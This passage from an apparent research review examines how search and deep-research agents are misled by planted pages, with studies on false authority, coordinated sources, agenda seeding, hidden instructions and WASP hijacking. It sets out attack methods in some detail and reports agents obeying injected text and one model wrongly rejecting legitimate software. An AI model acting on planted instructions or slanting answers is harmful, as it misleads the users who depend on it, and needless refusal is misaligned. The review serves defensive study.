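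The model's standing instructions also made a difference. Grok 3 relayed 91.7% of the documents under a generic instruction to be helpful, but 65.0% under the official instructions from its developer, xAI, which include advice not to trust sources blindly. When Schlichtkrull deleted the lines about distrust, the rate rose only to 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from something else in the instructions, which he doesn't identify.

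### One bad page among honest ones

An agent that finds a false page in a web search will usually find some honest pages too. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding one unreliable page to the end of a list of five genuine search results. They used 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, hidden instructions and misinformation. They ran 17 models inside up to three kinds of search software and counted an attack as successful if the final answer contained the harm the case was designed to produce.

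The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest software, which searches once for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could run up to three searches of its own, and to 57.4% in a deep-research program. All three rates are for the same model, so the software accounts for the difference of about 33 percentage points between the highest and the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran its own searches, the rate was only 4.6%.

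Much of the benefit of the more elaborate software seems to come from searching more. By default, GPT-4.1-mini often stopped searching early. When Dong and colleagues forced it to run nine searches, the attack succeeded in 36.7% of cases with the simpler search tool and 46.2% with the deep-research program, so the more elaborate design gave no added protection. However, they planted the bad page only in the first search, and every later search returned genuine results. On the open web, follow-up searches may find more pages from the same propagandist, particularly in a data void.

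The 90.5% also depends on how Dong and colleagues chose their cases. A language model generated 2,590 candidates, and 300 made the final set. To qualify, a case had to mislead a small model, Qwen3-8B, when the bad page was present and leave it unharmed when the page was absent. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the 90.5% is not the chance that an arbitrary false page will mislead an agent. Dong and colleagues call their set-up conservative because it uses a single bad page in last place. The placement does make the test more conservative, but the selection of cases makes it less so.

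Misinformation succeeded most often of the five risks overall, and hidden instructions succeeded less often on average. When GPT-5 ran its own searches, it never obeyed a hidden instruction but remained vulnerable to other kinds of bad pages. AI companies have trained models to ignore commands from strangers, but that training helps little against false statements.

Dong and colleagues also looked at ordinary search results. They had GPT-4.1 write queries for 1,000 imaginary people and collected up to ten Google results for each. GPT-4.1 judged that 380 of the 8,933 pages (4.3%) appeared to come from content farms or similar low-credibility sites. The figure is a rough measure of poor quality, because a model made the judgement and a shallow page full of advertising isn't necessarily false. They also asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. Its answer changed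 in 46 cases, mostly towards accepting risky or unproven treatments.

Dong and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT. The code came from an unreliable GitHub page and exposed his private key.

Models also make poor use of their ability to detect unreliable pages. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini only to screen search results, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages, and removing those pages cut successful attacks by roughly half. A general reminder in the agent's instructions that some pages might be unreliable did little. This may be partly because judging a source is a separate task from answering a question, and an agent prompted for an answer tends to skip judging the source.

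### False authority and false agreement

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested which clues persuade agents. Their test, SearchGEO, uses 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that each invite a recommendation. The attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular product or service. They ran every question on 13 models, once with clean search results and six times with different kinds of planted material, for a total of 308 cases per model. The attack success rates exclude the clean runs.

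| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A command hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A claim in the search preview but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly unrelated pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A false authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

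Gemini 3 Flash followed almost none of the hidden commands but accepted false evidence hidden in the same places eight times as often. Attacks were more effective when the evidence appeared authoritative, and even more effective when sources appeared to agree. For most models, the strongest attack combined the two.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two distinct pages that agreed, and 77% with three. The success rate barely changed when they repeated a single institutional page two or three times, or when they moved the planted pages up or down the list. The model discounted obvious copies but treated pages at three web addresses as independent sources, even though one attacker had written them all. In the ceasefire brief, a news site, a think tank and a forum under one owner could therefore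 be far more convincing than one site that repeats itself.

Across all six kinds of planted material, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini also had a low rate, 0.8%, but it ran only 1.36 searches per case on average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on its training.

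A smaller experiment showed weaknesses in both approaches. Chen and colleagues asked the two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer in all ten scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons. When three planted pages promoted a nonexistent add-on, Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake and gave the installation command all ten times.

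Claude's perfect score here resembles that of the agent that no page can persuade. The problem was fairly narrow, since Claude made no such false rejections in 11 further clean tests with other software. GPT-5.4-mini may have failed because its training contained little about such a new subject, which left it nothing to check the pages against when they agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a model that does well on questions about familiar products could do badly on questions about very recent events, such as last night's shelling.

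The success rate also leaves out partial effects. When the attack with a false authority and two citing pages failed, 15.0% of answers still moved at least 0.3 towards the attacker's goal on a scale from 0 to 1. For instance, an agent might decline to recommend the product but describe it more favourably than it otherwise would.

Models also overrated their own misled answers. On the technology questions, a separate model with no information about the attack gave the answers from successful attacks an average credibility score of 0.30 out of 1, while the models that had written those answers gave them 0.61. Asking an agent to review its own work is therefore a weak safeguard.

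The test has two main limits. Chen and colleagues placed the attacker's pages directly in the search results, so the rates don't reflect how hard it is to get pages into them. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models tested, also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers. A Claude model judged a sample of the cases and agreed with GPT-5.4-mini on all of them, and the results held up when a Claude model rewrote the planted text, but no second judge assessed every case.

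### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The highest rates in these three experiments are 98.3%, 90.5% and 31.4%. The experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the result, so the rates are not evidence that agents have become safer or that one kind of attack is three times as dangerous as another.

| | Schlichtkrull | Dong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model read | One false text | Five genuine results and one bad page | Up to ten results, with planted material in the first place or the first three |
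| Choice of cases | 60 invented scenarios | 300 cases that had already misled a small model | 44 questions, each with six kinds of planted material |
| What counted as failure | Agreeing to pass the text on | Producing the harm that the case targeted | Recommending the attacker's product or service |

The Claude Sonnet results are not directly comparable across versions, because the tests changed along with the models. The figures fall from 61.7% for version 4 to 4.6% for 4.5 and 0.0% for 4.6, and some of that drop may be real progress.

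Comparisons within each experiment are safer, and they show that the choice of model matters a great deal. But the company that made a model is a poor guide to how easily the model is misled. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended the attacker's product in 12.5% of Chen and colleagues' cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the third-lowest rate in Schlichtkrull's test, but the three newer Gemini models had the three highest rates in Chen and colleagues' test.

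The software an agent runs in also affects how often attacks succeed, and the effect depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues ran three models in OpenClaw instead of their own basic software, the overall attack success rate fell from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 13.6% for MiniMax M2.7, but rose from 31.4% to 34.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the attack was a single page posing as an institution, Gemini's rate rose from 27.3% to about 59%. Chen and colleagues didn't identify which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A ministry that picks a model for its good score can't assume that the score still applies in different software.

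### When conflicting pages prevent an answer

The agent can also notice that a false page contradicts the honest ones, fail to work out which is right, and give up. Wang and colleagues call this induced indecision "cognitive paralysis" and measured it separately from belief.

An automated attacker forged pages, recorded which ones worked, and revised its methods over three rounds. It targeted five models as they answered 100 test questions from each of three quiz collections. Another model read the agent's full record of each attempt and noted whether the agent had used the forged page as evidence or had refused to answer because of a contradiction. An answer counted as correct only if the agent had done neither.

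The table gives results for two of the models on one collection. AuthChain is an earlier method of forging pages to match the question and sound convincing. The "warned" rows give results when the agent's instructions described the attacker's current methods.

| | Correct | Used the forged page | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AuthChain | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, new attack, first round | 11% | 24% | 65% |
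| DeepSeek-V3.2, same round, warned | 11% | 7% | 82% |
| GLM-5.1, AuthChain | 66% | 28% | 2% |
| GLM-5.1, new attack, first round | 30% | 12% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1, same round, warned | 82% | 3% | 13% |

Without any attack, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88% correctly and GLM-5.1 answered 92%. The new attack left fewer correct answers than AuthChain, but it would look much weaker in an experiment that counted only answers that used the forged page. The warning helped GLM-5.1 recover most of its accuracy. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3.2 used the forged page less often, but it gave up more often and answered no more questions correctly. Counting only answers that used the forged page would make the warning look like a success for both models.

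An agent could even do worse with search than without it. On the same collection, Qwen3-Max answered 74% of questions correctly from its training alone. In the third round of the attack, it answered 22% correctly and gave up on 67%. The 22% excludes correct answers that relied on a forged page, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.

The attacker had considerable advantages. It received the correct answer to each question, and the test system processed each forged page together with the question, which helped the page rank well. Wang and colleagues didn't test deep-research agents, and they turned off the models' extended reasoning, though it might have helped the models resolve some contradictions. The judging model's labels seem reliable, since two people who checked 100 attempts agreed with it on 96 and 97 of them.

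Giving up is often better than repeating a falsehood, and Wang and colleagues treat it as the less severe failure. But it can also do harm when somebody is waiting for an answer. If the monitors' log shows a quiet night and a planted page describes a bombardment, the agent may tell the official that it can't determine whether the ceasefire is holding. With a decision due by evening, she might hold the convoy back, just as she would have if the agent had believed the page. An attacker who only wants a delay doesn't need to convince the agent of anything. The agent would help the official more by telling her that the monitors' log shows a quiet night and that a single report from an unknown site contradicts it.

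## How false evidence shapes a long research report

A deep-research agent may run dozens of searches before it writes, so a false page it reads early is only one of many sources. Later searches can turn up evidence against the page or more pages from the same attacker. In experiments, one false document was often enough to change a report's conclusion, and the risk was greatest when the agent found the document just before writing.

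### From the plan to the report

If the first search for the ceasefire brief returns a planted page describing "nightly attacks" on a border village, the agent may plan to research when the attacks began and which units are responsible. Both questions assume the attacks happened, and the resulting searches will favour pages that assume the same.

The agent may weigh the evidence using its notes instead of the original pages. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FORGE* that the open-source agent gpt-researcher, for example, reduces what it reads on each question to a list of key points, which feed directly into the final report. In the ceasefire example, "an anonymous site claims that shells hit the village at 3 a.m." might become "shelling at the village, 3 a.m." The note omits that the claim comes from one anonymous site. If another page by the same author produces a similar note,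 the agent has two notes that agree and no sign that they share an author.

The finished brief may cite the planted page among dozens of sound sources. Software that checks citations can confirm only that the cited page makes the claim, as Luo and colleagues point out, so it wouldn't catch the problem.

### How early pages steer later searches

It is unclear how often the pages an agent reads determine what it searches for next. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 14.44 million real search requests, reports that agents tend to refine a query or move to a neighbouring aspect of the subject, and less often broaden the search or go back. An agent with this habit could keep following a false lead for some time.

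*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that most search queries came from the model's own hypotheses. The key information in a query usually first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. Four models used evidence for the correct answer only 25% to 32% of the time after retrieving it. A model that mainly looks for support for its own guess is hard to steer, whether towards a falsehood or the truth. It may be easier to steer on events too recent for its training, such as last night's shelling, because it has no guess to defend, but this is an inference.

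To test steering directly, Pan and colleagues wrote five false documents for each of 25 research questions. Each document reasoned from an uncontroversial premise to one step in a larger false argument, and later documents cited earlier ones as independent findings. One set argued that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and an alternative called sonofusion was becoming dominant. When asked about the state of commercial fusion, the agent began investigating sonofusion, and about 77% of its research questions in that run followed the false argument.

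To measure the damage, they extracted 30 claims from each report and compared them with the planted documents. They gave each claim a weight from 4, for a simple factual claim, to 8, for one that frames the whole subject:

Contamination score = weight of claims matching the planted documents / weight of all 30 claims

For example, a report with 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims would have a total weight of 160. If five of the framing claims were planted, the score would be 40/160, or 25%, although they make up only 17% of the claims. When five documents competed against real web pages, the average score was 26.4%. This is a share of the reports' content, not the share of reports that reached a false conclusion.

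The damage could have come from the agent's questions or from the larger amount of false evidence. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues reused the lists of questions from earlier runs with different numbers of planted documents.

| Contamination score | One false document available | Five false documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
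| Questions from a run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four extra documents made no difference when the agent's questions didn't lead to them. The more heavily steered questions raised the score even when only one false document was available. The ordinary five-document runs scored 26.4% under much the same conditions as the bottom-right figure, so differences of about three points may be noise. Changing the questions had a larger effect than that.

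These scores depend heavily on the software. On ten of the questions, the average was 38.5% in gpt-researcher, compared with 15.9% and 7.5% in two other open-source systems, DeerFlow and Perplexica. Pan and colleagues call their results for web searches an upper bound, because the simulation left out site reputation, freshness and spam filtering.

Other attacks also spread their material across several searches. Luo and colleagues describe KidnapRAG, which uses one document to appear in the first search, another to prompt a new query and a third to supply the false evidence. The third document needn't be relevant to the user's original question, because the agent finds it through a later query.

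Luo and colleagues also describe Breadcrumbing, a 2026 study by Li and colleagues. It starts from the premise that modern agents run follow-up searches and cross-check what they find, which often dilutes the effect of a single planted page. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every query and make the entries support one another. This requires much more power than publishing a page, such as control over a search service or an advertising slot, but someone who fills a data void with pages might achieve something similar. Luo and colleagues conclude that, for agents that search in several rounds, researchers should measure an attacker's capability by the number of entries it can add per round, not by the total.

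### How a false claim loses its source

Pan and colleagues also measured how much false material passed from one stage to the next. With one planted document per question, false material made up 23.7% of the documents retrieved, 21.7% of the agent's research questions and 19.5% of its notes, so the agent had filtered out little of it. With five planted documents, the shares were 52.3%, 29.6% and 34.0%. More was lost between retrieval and the notes, but about a third of the notes still reflected the false argument.

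More rounds of research didn't remove the problem. With three planted documents, the contamination score stayed between 13% and 16% as the number of rounds increased. The false material mostly framed the subject when there was little research, but increasingly appeared as plain fact as the research continued.

Two reports on industrial policy show the change. After two rounds, the agent wrote that recent work in "Global Kinetic Economics" challenged the idea of a neutral market. After four, it presented the same argument as mechanisms and measurements. The earlier version gave a sceptical reader more reason to look up the named school of thought and ask who belonged to it.

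### One false document per research task

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) measured both whether agents repeat parts of a planted conclusion and whether they reach the conclusion itself. The test system, MisKnow-Agent, used 100 assignments from DeepResearch Bench, a standard set of research tasks. For each assignment, a model invented a specific false conclusion. One assignment was about how chemists should model an electric field when they don't know which way a molecule is facing. The false conclusion was that a new version of the chemistry program Gaussian had a feature that solved the problem and that 92% of research groups in the field used it.

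The model then wrote fake papers, news articles, blog posts and social media posts supporting each conclusion, and attributed them to invented institutions of high, medium or low standing. After checks and revisions, 5,933 documents remained. Zhu and colleagues checked all 100 false conclusions against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed literature, and published none of the documents online.

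They ran two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. Their main measure was the false-conclusion adoption rate, the share of finished reports that endorsed the planted conclusion. Reports that merely mentioned, quoted or refuted the conclusion didn't count.

Without planted documents, the rate was 0% in all six combinations. One document raised the average to 54.7%, two to 59.5% and three to 61.0%, but a fourth and fifth brought no further increase. In Chen and colleagues' shopping-style test, by contrast, each extra page made the attack clearly more successful. The type of false claim may explain the difference. Genuine pages rarely deny the existence of an invented software feature, so a single document may go uncontradicted, whereas the planted product in the shopping test had to compete with real ones.

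The position of the false documents in the search results hardly affected the average rate, which was 66.2% when they were at the top, 65.5% when they were in the order the search software gave, and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. An attacker who gets a page into the results therefore may not need to get it to the top.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded whether each agent had retrieved any false documents. This table gives the results with up to three false documents, all written as papers from prestigious institutions.

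| Framework and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted its conclusion, once retrieved | Adopted it, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

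The last column is the product of the other two, which come from the same runs. For Intern-S1-Pro, most of WebThinker's advantage came from retrieving the false documents less often, not from judging them better. This was also the only model with a statistically clear difference between frameworks. The retrieval rates would probably be lower on the open web, because the experimenters placed documents written for each task in the agents' search pool.

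### Early and late exposure

The stage at which a false document arrived made far more difference than its position in the results.

| When the false documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| In the last results before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

When a document arrives at the end, no further research follows, so the agent has little chance to forget or discard it. WebThinker breaks a task into smaller searches, compresses what it reads into notes and drafts the report in sections. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these steps sometimes drop early false evidence, which would explain WebThinker's lower rates until the last stage. Condensing notes can therefore remove a false claim as well as its source. The comparison with the middle stage is harder to interpret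 because documents appeared at that stage only if they matched one of the agent's searches, so some runs may never have included them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who found that early documents do damage by steering the plan. The results probably differ because the later searches could return different documents. In the early-exposure test, the false documents appeared only in the first set of results, so further research brought in other evidence. In Pan and colleagues' test, searches on the steered questions could return more false documents. Early exposure seems most dangerous when the attacker has also prepared the pages that the agent will look for next.

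Late exposure matters for the ceasefire brief because the situation changes by the hour. An agent might sensibly check for news one last time before writing, and it would be least likely to test a false report it found at that point.

### Authority, style and Gemini Deep Research

Across the open frameworks, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the source appeared to be a prestigious institution, 57.7% when it was of medium standing and 46.2% when it was obscure. Style had a larger effect, with rates of 61.0% for papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts.

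Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the persuasive power of an academic format, but length could explain some or all of it. They asked for papers of 1,200 to 2,000 words, blogs of 700 to 1,100, news articles of 450 to 800 and posts of at most 300, so the longer formats were also the ones agents adopted more often. A longer document gives an agent more details to find and reuse. Comparing papers and posts of equal length would show how much the format matters.

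The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't change its web search results, so they left web search on and supplied the false documents through the feature that reads a user's own files. When given three prestigious papers, Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports. The rate fell to 46% for sources of medium standing and 8% for obscure ones, a much sharper drop than in the open frameworks. The number of documents also mattered more than in those frameworks, as a single document gave a rate of 27%.

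### Why a model can recognise a false document and still use it

Five models with web search had classified all 5,933 documents as misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents, so the same model could reject a document in one setting and adopt its conclusion in another. The detection rate was perfect partly because Zhu and colleagues revised or removed any document that even one model judged to be real. It therefore doesn't show how often the models would have caught the original drafts, only that they could identify the final versions.

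A model checking a document has one text in front of it and instructions to search for its central claim. If the search finds no support, the model classifies the claim as misleading. A model doing research, by contrast, is trying to answer the user's question, and the document offers a detailed answer. The model may never search for the claim, and it may accept the document if no other page contradicts it. By then it may also be working from a condensed note. These explanations fit Dong and colleagues' finding that models make poor use of their ability to detect unreliable pages, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test them separately.

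Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to build checking into the research, both only in DeerFlow. The first was an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. This lowered the adoption rate from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The second was another agent that checked each claim in the finished report and corrected, qualified or removed those that failed. With this check alone, the rate was 20–58%.

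With both the instruction and the check, the rate of adopting the false conclusion ranged from 15% to 62%. The combination worked best for two models, but Intern-S1-Pro's rate of 62% was higher than with the instruction alone (57%) or the check alone (58%). The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. The tests measured only adoption of the false conclusion, so they don't show whether the defences also removed true claims.

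In this experiment, DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote all the false documents, helped to filter them, ran some of the agents and judged every report. Its judging seems sound, because its verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports. There is also no clear sign that it was unusually easy to persuade with its own writing, since Intern-S1-Pro had a higher adoption rate in DeerFlow. But false documents written by people or other models might be more or less convincing.

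### Changing what the agent compares

An attacker can also change a conclusion without arguing directly for the new one. In one such method, which Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding, the attacker invents a criterion, persuades the agent that it is important, and supplies figures showing that the attacker's preferred option does well on it.

An agent researching the ceasefire might find a planted article that matches the monitors' reports but adds that experts now judge ceasefires by a "night movement index". A second site might then publish alarming values for that index. Neither page would need to include a made-up bombardment. The agent could report the casualty figures correctly and still conclude that the ceasefire was failing.

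Luo and colleagues tested the method on shopping questions in 3,520 simulated research runs. They invented five products in each of 20 categories, such as robot vacuums. In each category, one product was clearly the best on the ordinary criteria, and the attacker promoted the one in third place. The agent ran three rounds of searches over a closed collection and then ranked the products.

Every attack used three pages on three sites. In agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that agreed with the mainstream ranking and introduced an invented criterion without naming the attacker's product. The other two explained the criterion and reported that the product led on it. The comparison attacks used pages that simply called the product the best, with and without a command to AI assistants.

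| Reports ranking the attacker's product first | 18 genuine pages per product type | 6 genuine pages per product type |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| Pages calling the product the best | 0% | 6% |
| The same pages with a command | 5% | 1% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run, but when genuine pages contradicted them, the agents nearly always followed the genuine pages. None of the genuine pages mentioned the invented criterion, so none contradicted it. At least 96% of the reports in the agenda-seeding runs included the criterion. The share of reports that correctly named the best product fell from 100% to 80% in runs with more genuine pages and to 64% in runs with fewer.

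Including the invented criterion in a report didn't always change the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the criterion in all its reports but ranked the attacker's product first in only 2.5% to 7.5% of them. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked it first in 22.5% to 47.5%, and Kimi-K3 in 30%. Even when the criterion doesn't change the ranking, a reader might still give it weight.

The attack often steered the agents' searches, and they looked for the invented criterion in 72% to 88% of runs. But steering was only part of the attack. There were only six genuine pages per product type, and in 82% of runs the agent had already retrieved the attacker's pages about the criterion in the first round. For the two models tested with the larger collection, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2% when the agent was limited to one round of searching, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

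The researchers then tested four defences on Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, combining the results from both collections.

| Defence | Attacker's product first, under attack | Best product first, under attack | Best product first, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Removing pages with commands | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Dropping searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
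| Instruction to cross-check sources | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

The filter for commands removed nothing because the pages contained no commands. The instruction to cross-check reduced the attacker's success the most, but mainly by making the agent less likely to choose. With this instruction, the agent gave no first choice in 22.5% of runs under attack and 12.5% of runs without an attack.

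Luo and colleagues also propose provenance tagging, which records where an idea came from. If the agent searches for a term that only one site has mentioned, the software labels the resulting pages as descending from a single source and tells the agent not to let them decide the conclusion. Tagging did no harm in runs without an attack, but an attacker could avoid most of the protection by introducing the criterion on two sites. Such attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with tagging and 18.8% without.

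Luo and colleagues also tried discarding searches whose wording was too far from the original question, but this failed too. A search for a new way to rate robot vacuums is still about robot vacuums, so most such searches passed. Pan and colleagues had more success with a related defence. They repeated the original question to the model whenever it took notes or planned more questions, which cut the contamination score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten questions and improved the reports' quality score. The two results don't show whether reminding the agent of its question would stop agenda seeding.

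The products were fictitious, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, included only 360 genuine pages in the collection, and used a simpler agent than commercial ones. Luo and colleagues therefore present the results as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of its success against real products.

### What researchers have not tested

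The 34 studies in the survey by Luo and colleagues leave much of this process unexamined. Only nine involve planning, and only five cover three or more of the four stages. The attacker can publish new pages in 23 studies, but can edit existing public pages in only three. Nineteen studies use simulated or offline collections. Fourteen test a defence, but almost none of these test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

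The counts depend on which studies the survey includes and how it classifies them. The survey found no work that promotes a product by influencing an agent's later searches, but *EcoGEO* (2026), which is not among the 34 studies, describes an entry page written like a buying guide that leads an agent to a set of supporting pages about a product. The survey also classifies the study by Zhu and colleagues as testing no defence, though the paper reports two.

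The survey's abstract states that none of the 34 studies tested poisoning from end to end on commercial products, but the detailed findings limit this claim to commercial deep-research products. The narrower claim is safer because the survey includes a study by Nestaas and colleagues that changed the recommendations of AI search systems by planting instructions in web pages, and the survey codes that study as a test on the real web.

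The Gemini experiment comes closest to filling the narrower gap. It used a commercial deep-research product and followed false documents through to the finished report. But the researchers supplied the documents as files, so the experiment didn't test whether a planted page would appear in Google's results or whether the agent would open it. The 54% rate measures how often Gemini adopted a false conclusion from those files, so it is more relevant to an official who uploads a folder containing a forged report than to one who asks Gemini to search the web. Gemini might also be more likely to accept claims from a user's files than from a stranger's website, in which case the rate for web pages would be lower.

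A full test would require publishing false pages that real users and other agents could find. Luo and colleagues suggest AI companies instead help researchers run such tests in a controlled copy of the product's environment.

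## Hidden instructions and poisoned memory

A false page changes an agent's conclusion only if the agent accepts its claims. An attacker can try to bypass that step by putting instructions for the agent in a page, email or file. In recent tests, the best models followed very few of these instructions, but attackers given 15 tries almost always succeeded against the weakest model. Instructions saved in an assistant's memory can also affect its answers weeks after the user has closed the page.

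### Text to read and text to obey

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If a customer types a command into the name field, a well-written program stores it as text and doesn't run it. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text, all of which influences what it writes next. Developers add markers that show where each part begins, and they train the model to give the user's words priority over text from outside sources. But the model learned that priority from examples, so it can fail on text that doesn't resemble them.

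Users often want an agent to follow instructions in the text it retrieves, so a rule against following any of them would not work. For example, an official who asks an agent to register a relief convoy at a border crossing needs it to follow the instructions on the registration page. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves her request, and attackers can write harmful instructions that seem to serve it.

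Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that a third party could plant instructions in material a model was likely to retrieve. Researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They attacked Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, and simple applications they had built with GPT-4. To avoid publishing anything harmful, they hid the instructions for Bing Chat in the code of pages on their own computers, which it could read through a sidebar in Microsoft's browser. Bing Chat normally blocked certain instructions when a user typed them, but not when they came from a page. In most cases, the instructions remained in effect for the rest of the conversation.

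### Slanted summaries and missing sources

Much of the research on injection concerns theft, such as tricking an agent into emailing private files to a stranger. Greshake and colleagues also tested attacks that change the answer a user gets, which are more useful for disinformation.

In one test, researchers told Bing Chat to misreport its search results, without specifying which falsehoods to use. In another, the hidden text described a conservative or a liberal person and told the model to agree with that person's views. The text named no political issue, yet the answers often leaned the expected way on different topics and throughout the conversation. An attacker therefore doesn't need to foresee what the user will ask. The model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support the planted instruction.

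Hidden instructions can also suppress a source, which Greshake and colleagues describe as a possible tool of political censorship. For the ceasefire brief, an attacker might gain more by telling the agent to leave out the monitors' log than by telling it to announce a collapse. The official could check a reported collapse, but she would notice the missing log only if she already knew about it, since everything in the brief could still be accurate and properly cited. Greshake and colleagues expected manipulation to be most dangerous where users can't easily check the original, for example because it is in a foreign language.

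These demonstrations used a 2023 product and did not include success rates. Chen and colleagues' more recent test suggests that hidden instructions are now a weak way to change a recommendation.

### Hijacking an agent and completing the attack

An agent can start following a planted instruction without finishing it. *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that operate websites, measures separately whether an agent starts and whether it finishes. It runs on working copies of a software-development site and a Reddit-like forum, so real users aren't at risk. The user gives the agent a harmless job, such as adding a comment to a post. The attacker can write posts and comments but can't change anything else on the site, a realistic limit for a stranger on a reputable platform.

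The attacker has 21 possible goals, including deleting a project, changing the user's email address and publishing a post with a title the attacker chose. The intermediate measure records whether the agent left the user's task to follow the planted text, and the end-to-end measure records whether it completed the attacker's goal. The 86% that Franklin and colleagues cite is the highest intermediate rate, and the agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal.

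Many of the attacker's goals take several steps. To steal an access key, for instance, the agent has to find the right settings page, create the key, copy it into a web address and open that address. An agent that fails after the first step counts as hijacked, but the attacker doesn't get the key. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence", and it is poor security because better agents will fail less often. The tested agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. Newer models can more easily finish the attacker's task, though developers have also trained them to resist starting it.

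An agent's incompetence offers even less protection against disinformation, because the agent only has to write its answer slightly differently to drop a source from a summary or put a different product first. For goals like these, the rate of harm may be closer to the rate of partial hijacking than it is when the goal is to steal a key, although *WASP* did not test slanted summaries.

### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

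A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model worked 4.7% of the time in a test by the security company Gray Swan. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition helps the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, because some situations are easy to exploit and almost every attack fails in others.

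The success of an attack also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

An attacker who puts an instruction on a public web page usually gets one chance to make each agent that reads it comply. But the attacker can publish many pages with different wordings, and a wording that works on one user's agent will probably work on many others that run the same model.

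### Current rates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The system card's main comparison uses a test that Gray Swan built with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. People had competed to find planted instructions that would make agents cause irreversible harm in 28 scenarios, such as by leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

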